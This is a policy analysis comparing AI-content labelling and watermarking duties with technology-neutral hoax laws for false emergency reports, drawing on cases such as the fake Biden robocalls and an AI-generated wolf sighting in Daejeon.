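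An older experiment on fact-checking suggests how large this side effect could be. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some did, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the false headlines with a warning but 36.2% of those without. If half the false headlines had warnings, the average would fall from 29.8% to about 26%. If only a fifth had them, it would rise to about 32%, so partial labelling could do more harm than no labelling. These estimates assume that the side effect stays the same size however many headlines carry warnings, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The experiment also tested warnings that headlines were false, not that they were AI-generated.

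None of these experiments put people in what they believed was an emergency. A parent who sees a picture of smoke above a school may not read the small print under it, or may think it safer to act anyway.

### How many labels reach the audience?

Before the EU's duty began, most AI image tools did not mark their output adequately. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used image-generating systems, Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig found that 38% had adequate machine-readable marking and 18% had visible labels for deepfakes. The share with adequate marking has probably risen since, because the companies now risk fines and many have signed the EU's code, though signing doesn't guarantee that a company's marks work.

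Platforms fail to pass on many of the marks that AI content carries. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video containing standard origin metadata to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. That year Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos across several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

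Even the 30% figure comes from posts by testers who were not trying to hide anything. A hoaxer can crop out a visible label or take a screenshot to remove the metadata. Watermarks are harder to remove, but EPIC cites University of Maryland researchers who found several ways to break them and to add false ones to other images. A false watermark could be more dangerous than a missing one, because someone could add it to a genuine photograph of a chemical leak and persuade the neighbours or the fire service that the leak was a hoax.

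### Acting before harm

A hoax rule can deter people, but the authorities can enforce it only after someone has spread a falsehood. A regulator can enforce a duty to mark AI content at any time, by generating a hundred pictures with a company's tool and checking whether they carry a mark. The regulator doesn't have to prove what a prankster knew or that a false report sent police to the wrong address. The FCC's alert signal rule has the same advantage.

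Marking laws also put the duty on companies that can afford to comply and are easy to find. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover matters to a large AI developer, and a hoax rule would rarely apply to such a company. One change to a popular image generator can mark millions of pictures, including those made by teenagers who have never heard of the law.

### Helping officials verify a picture

Watermarks could be most useful to the agencies that receive hoaxes. In Singapore, detection tools gave inconclusive results on the picture of a crocodile in a reservoir. Many such tools estimate from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. A detector for a known watermark can give a much clearer result if the picture came from a tool that adds one and the agency has the right detector.

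Finding a mark is more informative than finding none. Suppose a fire service receives 100 suspicious pictures, of which 50 are AI fakes, and its detector recognises marks in 30 of the fakes and in none of the genuine pictures. The service can discount those 30. But 20 of the remaining 70 are also fake, so finding no mark only lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to about 29%. The service may still be right to send somebody to look.

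Marking a picture as AI-generated also doesn't establish whether what it shows has really happened. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, Network Rail stopped trains over a bridge in Lancaster because a picture online seemed to show serious damage. The BBC reported that the picture appeared to be AI-generated and that the scare delayed 32 trains. With a watermark, controllers might have known within seconds that the picture was fake, but they still wouldn't have known from it whether the bridge was safe, and after an earthquake they had some reason to inspect it anyway.

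Speed also depends on how many detectors an agency must try. California requires each large provider to offer one, so a dispatcher checking an unfamiliar picture might have to upload it to ten websites. A shared detector would be much more practical, which is why the EU's unfinished technical standards matter.

### Fakes that these laws miss

AI-specific rules do not cover false emergencies made without AI. Tyler Barriss used only a telephone to send armed police to Andrew Finch's home. An old photograph of a real flood, reposted with today's date and the name of another town, would carry no AI mark and need no label. Viewers who had learned to look for AI labels might trust the photograph more because it had none.

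Anyone with a suitable computer can download an AI model and run it privately, and someone with modest technical skill can often turn off its watermarking, even if the provider complied with the law when it released the model. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to use a model that doesn't add watermarks, so watermarks will probably be most common on harmless pictures and on hoaxes made on a whim.

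People acted on a whim in several of the known cases, including the wolf, the crocodile and the "homeless man" pranks. A hidden mark that survived forwarding might have exposed those fakes sooner, and a conspicuous label that was tedious to remove might have discouraged some of the pranksters.

Extending the labelling duty to private individuals, as China does, would add little against a determined hoaxer. A fine for leaving off a label is unlikely to deter someone in Seoul who is willing to risk five years in prison for misleading the police. The duty would also affect millions of people who post harmless AI pictures.

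## Do technology-neutral rules handle AI falsehoods better?

Technology-neutral rules work better than labelling rules against people who deliberately invent an emergency with AI. They work worse when software raises the false alarm by itself, or when a joke spreads beyond the friends who understood it. Neither kind of rule does much about an anonymous caller in another country.

### The case for neutral rules

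In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that a law on confiscating wagons that carried liquor into prohibited areas did not cover a car. Crootof and Ard discuss the case in *Structuring Techlaw*, their study of how law adapts to new technology. A law on confiscating any vehicle that carried the liquor would have covered the car, and later lorries and drones.

The most familiar argument for technology-neutral rules is that they still apply when technology changes. American copyright law, for example, restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed", so Congress did not have to amend it for each new copying machine.

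Another argument for neutral rules is that equal harms deserve equal treatment. Posting a fake picture of a wolf may send the same officers to the same street as phoning the police with an invented sighting. The legal scholar Chris Reed describes a similar principle, "equivalence", under which the same legal principles apply to an activity online and offline. Reed distinguishes equivalence from technology neutrality, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work. But a neutral rule is a simple way to achieve equivalence.

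Neutral rules also don't have to define AI. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, a law in force since January 2025, defines AI as a machine's ability to "display human-like capabilities" in tasks such as reasoning and creativity. It is hard to say whether a phone app that makes a voice deeper has that ability, but a court applying a hoax rule would not need to decide.

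Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a broader case for relying on general laws that predate the technology: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm." Dickinson argues that legislators tend to panic about inventions and pass special laws that favour big companies, which can afford to comply. The social network Bluesky, for instance, left Mississippi because of a law requiring age checks.

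That argument mainly defends the common law, which judges develop case by case, so it gives only partial support to hoax statutes. The worry about small companies is reasonable, but legislators can reduce the problem by exempting them, as California did in its AI marking law.

### What neutral wording can hide

A rule can depend on a technology without mentioning it. Crootof and Ard give the example of laws that make lorries stop regularly so the driver can sleep, which make little sense for a driverless lorry. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, describes the general problem that lawmakers strike a balance with a typical situation in mind, and a change in how people use technology can upset that balance.

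Hoax rules are written for a person who knows the truth and tells a lie. When an app misreports a charity event as a shooting, nobody fits that description, so the rule does not apply, even though its wording is technology-neutral.

Crootof and Ard explain that broad, technology-neutral wording also leaves more decisions to police, prosecutors and judges, and fewer to the legislature, than a specific rule does. This matters most in criminal law, where people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. The Louisiana deputies who arrested Waylon Bailey over a zombie joke used a general offence of "terrorizing", not a law about social media.

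But courts can misapply a good rule too. Brad Greenberg's article *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* criticises the neutral approach in copyright law. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the criticism but attributes some of the errors to judges who did not follow the approach faithfully.

Legislators can choose how general to make a rule. Crootof and Ard compare four bans a park could adopt, on AK-47s, on guns, on weapons, and on any activity that might hurt others. The ban on weapons is neutral enough to cover a crossbow, but visitors can still tell what to leave at home. The Texas false-alarm offence is similarly neutral and clear, while Singapore's ban on knowingly false messages is closer to the last of the four.

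A different objection is that the old rule covers the new conduct, but there may be too many cases for police to investigate. If a police force receives ten fake photographs a year, it can investigate them all. If free image generators raise the number to 500, most of the people who made them will never be investigated. A duty on the few companies that make the generators might then achieve more than another 490 investigations. This is a good argument for a new rule if AI has greatly increased the number of hoaxes, but nobody has published a count that shows whether it has.

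### The fake Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told Democrats to save their votes for November and said that voting on Tuesday would only help Donald Trump. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a prominent local Democrat.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025). He admitted organising the calls and said he wanted to warn people about AI. He had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, whose campaign denied any involvement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

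The FCC had already asked for comment in November 2023 on how the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 applied to AI voices. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent, but does not define "artificial". On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that the word covers cloned voices, because no person is speaking. In the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), it also rejected any exception for AI said to be as good as a live agent. Twenty-six state attorneys general had supported this reading of the Act, and none of the comments opposed it.

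Robocalls with AI voices are still legal if the caller follows the Act's restrictions, according to *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's note correcting headlines that said the FCC had made such calls illegal.

The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million for nearly 10,000 calls. When it proposed the fine, it said this was its first involving generative AI, Fortune (2024) reported. It based the fine on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 rather than its new ruling, after finding that Kramer had knowingly falsified the caller ID and intended to defraud voters and cause harm. He would have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

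In June 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had originally announced charges over calls to 13 residents in four counties. At trial, Kramer faced 11 counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it, so the voter suppression law did not apply. They also said the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

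The League of Women Voters, a group that encourages people to vote, and three residents who had received the calls sued Kramer. All three residents had realised that the voice was not Biden's and had voted. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under four laws, none of them written for AI: the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state laws on political calls. It recommended $7,500 for each resident: $500 under the telephone law plus $2,000 under the state laws, with the total tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not prevent this, because the civil claims relied on different laws and needed less proof.

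A judge awarded the full $22,500 in November 2025. Kramer said he would not pay, according to the Associated Press's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, and he has also refused to pay the FCC. The League of Women Voters described the lawsuit as probably the first of its kind in the country, but it is a weak precedent because Kramer never appeared in court and the judge had to accept the claimants' version of the facts.

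### Was the robocall law neutral?

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that people use "technology neutrality" in several senses. The robocall law is neutral in a narrow sense, because it treats all machine-made voices alike, but it treats them differently from human voices. A volunteer who is good at impressions could call voters one at a time, pretending to be Biden, without using an artificial or prerecorded voice.

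The law also applies regardless of harm. The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but said they still need consent. A dentist who clones her own voice for appointment reminders must therefore get consent, just as Kramer should have. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the ruling does not require consent for AI-written text, so a human caller could read out an AI-written lie without consent.

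The 1991 Act was specific to one technology, but its wording happened to fit a later one. Kramer's calls would probably have broken it even without the FCC's ruling on AI voices, because they played a recording and the Act also covers prerecorded voices. In 2023, before that ruling, the FCC used the Act to fine the organisers of an earlier voter-suppression scheme $5,134,000.

The ruling is good evidence that a regulator can quickly apply an old law to AI when the wording allows it, but much weaker evidence for technology-neutral rules in general. In a proposal under the same title (2024), the FCC itself suggested more specific rules that would define AI-generated calls and add transparency requirements for them.

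A case from the same county under New Hampshire's deepfake law offers a comparison. The law makes it a felony to knowingly create or share a digitally altered likeness of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass or otherwise harm them. Jaxen Cole was the first person charged. Prosecutors said Cole had posted police body-camera footage after changing an officer's words, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. A jury found Cole not guilty in September 2026 (Martin, *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*).

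Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, sees the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content is AI-generated. That may not have been the main problem, since the police had the original footage to compare with the video. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer argued that the video was satire, which the law exempts.

Juries in Belknap County have acquitted one defendant under older election laws and another under a law about deepfakes. Two verdicts are weak evidence, and we don't know what persuaded the jurors. But the known defence arguments were about what counts as an election, a candidate or satire, and legislators have to define those terms well whether or not a law mentions AI.

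### Six cases under two rules

No published study seems to have tested hoax rules and labelling rules on the same set of cases. The table below does so with a strong version of each. The hoax rule, like the Texas offence, punishes people who knowingly spread, in any medium, a false report that would ordinarily cause an emergency response, fear or disruption. The labelling rule, like the EU's, requires AI developers to put hidden marks in what their tools produce, and professional users to add visible labels to realistic fakes and to some unreviewed text.

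"Coverage" is whether the rule applies to the falsehood, and "timing" is whether the rule can help before the harm occurs. "Proof" is how easily the authorities could prove a violation. "Speech" is how well the rule avoids burdening lawful speech, so "good" means a small burden. "Reach" is the chance of holding the person most responsible to account. The scores are based on judgement.

| Case | Rule | Coverage | Timing | Proof | Speech | Reach |
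|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False wolf sighting | Hoax | Good | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| | Labelling | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |
| Private joke that spreads | Hoax | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| | Labelling | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Poor |
| Anonymous foreign voice call | Hoax | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
| | Labelling | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Automated false crime alert | Hoax | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
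| | Labelling | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Labelled satire that loses its label | Hoax | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair |
| | Labelling | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| AI falsehood about a candidate | Hoax | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor |
| | Labelling | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Fair |

The wolf picture is the strongest case for the hoax rule, because police found the man and had evidence of what he knew. But they arrested him 15 days after the picture, when the wolf was already back in captivity. A hidden mark might have exposed the fake sooner, but the labelling rule would not have required anything of the man himself.

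For the private joke, suppose a woman sends her brother an AI picture of the bridge near his house lying in the river, with a remark about his driving. He shows it to a friend, who believes it and posts it to the town's group, and hundreds of drivers take a long detour. The hoax rule covers nobody, since the woman was not reporting anything and the friend was not lying. That is the right result, because neither did anything that deserves a criminal record. A hidden mark in the picture could still help the council find out quickly that it was fake.

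Neither rule works well against a foreign swatter with a synthetic voice. The hoax rule covers the call, but the police will rarely find the caller. A caller can choose a voice tool that adds no marks, and a phone line may remove some of the sound that carries a mark. The American robocall law might also apply, since it limits the use of artificial voices in non-emergency calls to emergency lines. That would give prosecutors another charge but wouldn't help them identify the caller.

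The labelling rule works best for the automated crime alert. The operator is a known company, and a regulator can check whether the alert has a label without asking what anybody knew. But the label would not stop many parents from racing to the school, and it could make people take true alerts less seriously.

The labelling rule does the most harm to satire. A comedian might make an AI news bulletin about lions on a motorway and label it as a joke, and a stranger might cut off the label and repost it as news. The hoax rule covers only the stranger, provided that prosecutors can show the stranger knew it was a joke. Under a labelling rule, officials may end up investigating the satirist, which is a burden even if the satirist wins in court. *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that in September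 2026 a judge blocked the Vermont attorney general's inquiry into a satirical AI video about a Democratic candidate.

The hoax rule doesn't cover the falsehood about a candidate unless it also invents an emergency. Labelling rules do cover it, but American courts have been hostile to the election versions. Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that a federal judge ruled for a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law on election deepfakes. The fake Biden calls suggest another approach, because the penalties that succeeded came from laws about consent, caller ID and voter intimidation, and the FCC did not have to decide whether a political message was true.

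Adding up the scores would be a mistake because the six cases are not equally common or harmful. A false report of a gunman can get somebody killed, while a fake bridge may delay drivers by half an hour.

### Heavier sentences for using AI

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by keeping a neutral offence but punishing it more severely when the offender used AI. When the FCC issued its robocall ruling, Commissioner Geoffrey Starks mentioned a bill in Congress that would double the statutory penalty for calls that use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud.

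The best argument for heavier penalties when AI is used is that AI lets one person deceive many people easily, so the law needs a stronger deterrent. But the use of AI is a poor measure of harm. Tyler Barriss's hoax call, made in his own voice, led to a man's death, while an AI-generated crocodile hoax disrupted some kayaking. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the offender used AI, which gives the defence one more thing to dispute.

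No study appears to have tested whether such increases deter hoaxers. One reason to doubt that they do is that Kramer refuses to pay $6 million and could refuse to pay $12 million just as easily.

Legislators who are worried about scale can increase the penalty for it directly. A fine for each call punishes someone who makes 10,000 calls far more than someone who makes ten, whether a person or an AI is speaking. The federal hoax statute already takes a similar approach to harm, with higher penalties when the harm is greater.

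### A general hoax offence and duties for developers

A more promising design combines a hoax offence that covers every medium with marking duties for AI developers. Scholars have defended this kind of combination in principle, though not for hoaxes. Hildebrandt (2013), writing mainly about data protection, discussed the argument that neutral law needs technology-specific law to make up for its weaknesses. Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, recommends mixing abstract and concrete rules at several levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically. Crootof and Ard suggest that neutral rules can prevent obvious harms while lawmakers gather the information they need to write specific ones.

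For hoaxes, a legislature would define the offence in lasting terms, without mentioning AI, and a regulator would set the technical standards for marks and update them every few years. If a new kind of image generator made the current watermarks useless, the regulator could change the standard and the offence would stay the same.

The offence and the developer's duties would also support each other. Records like those China requires AI companies to keep could help police find a hoaxer, and the developer's duties would cover cases the offence misses because nobody lied.

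China and South Korea already have both parts, but neither country provides a good test. The South Korean wolf hoax happened very soon after the labelling duties began, so it shows only that the combination does not prevent every hoax. To learn more, researchers would need to count AI hoaxes before and after such duties took effect, and compare places with and without them.

The United States would gain most from the first part, because neither the broadcast hoax rule nor the federal hoax statute covers a fake flood on social media. A general offence would need the limits that Puerto Rico's law lacked.

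### Checking reports while responding to them

Emergency services could also get better at checking the reports they receive, an issue raised in Singapore's parliament after the crocodile hoax. But there seems to be no published trial of how different checks affect wasted callouts or response times.

Checking reports for fakes could do more harm than the hoaxes if it delays the response to real emergencies. Suppose a fire service receives 1,000 reports with pictures each year, 20 of them fake. If it spends three minutes checking each picture before sending anyone, it delays its response to 980 real emergencies by a total of 49 hours to avoid 20 wasted journeys. It would do better to send the crew immediately and check while they are on the way. A dispatcher can ring the building, ask the caller for a second photograph or look at a nearby camera, then recall the crew if there is no fire.

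These checks have some advantages over both kinds of rule. They work on old photographs and invented phone calls as well as AI-generated pictures, and they help whether the source is a foreign swatter, a frightened parent or a faulty app. They also don't restrict speech. Their main drawback is that they take staff time, which many emergency call centres lack.

Officials should verify a report more carefully before repeating it than before responding to it. The searchers in Daejeon had good reason to hurry to the intersection in the wolf picture. The city had less reason to put the sighting in an emergency text before anyone had checked the security cameras there, because a mistaken text misleads thousands of people who might never have seen the picture.
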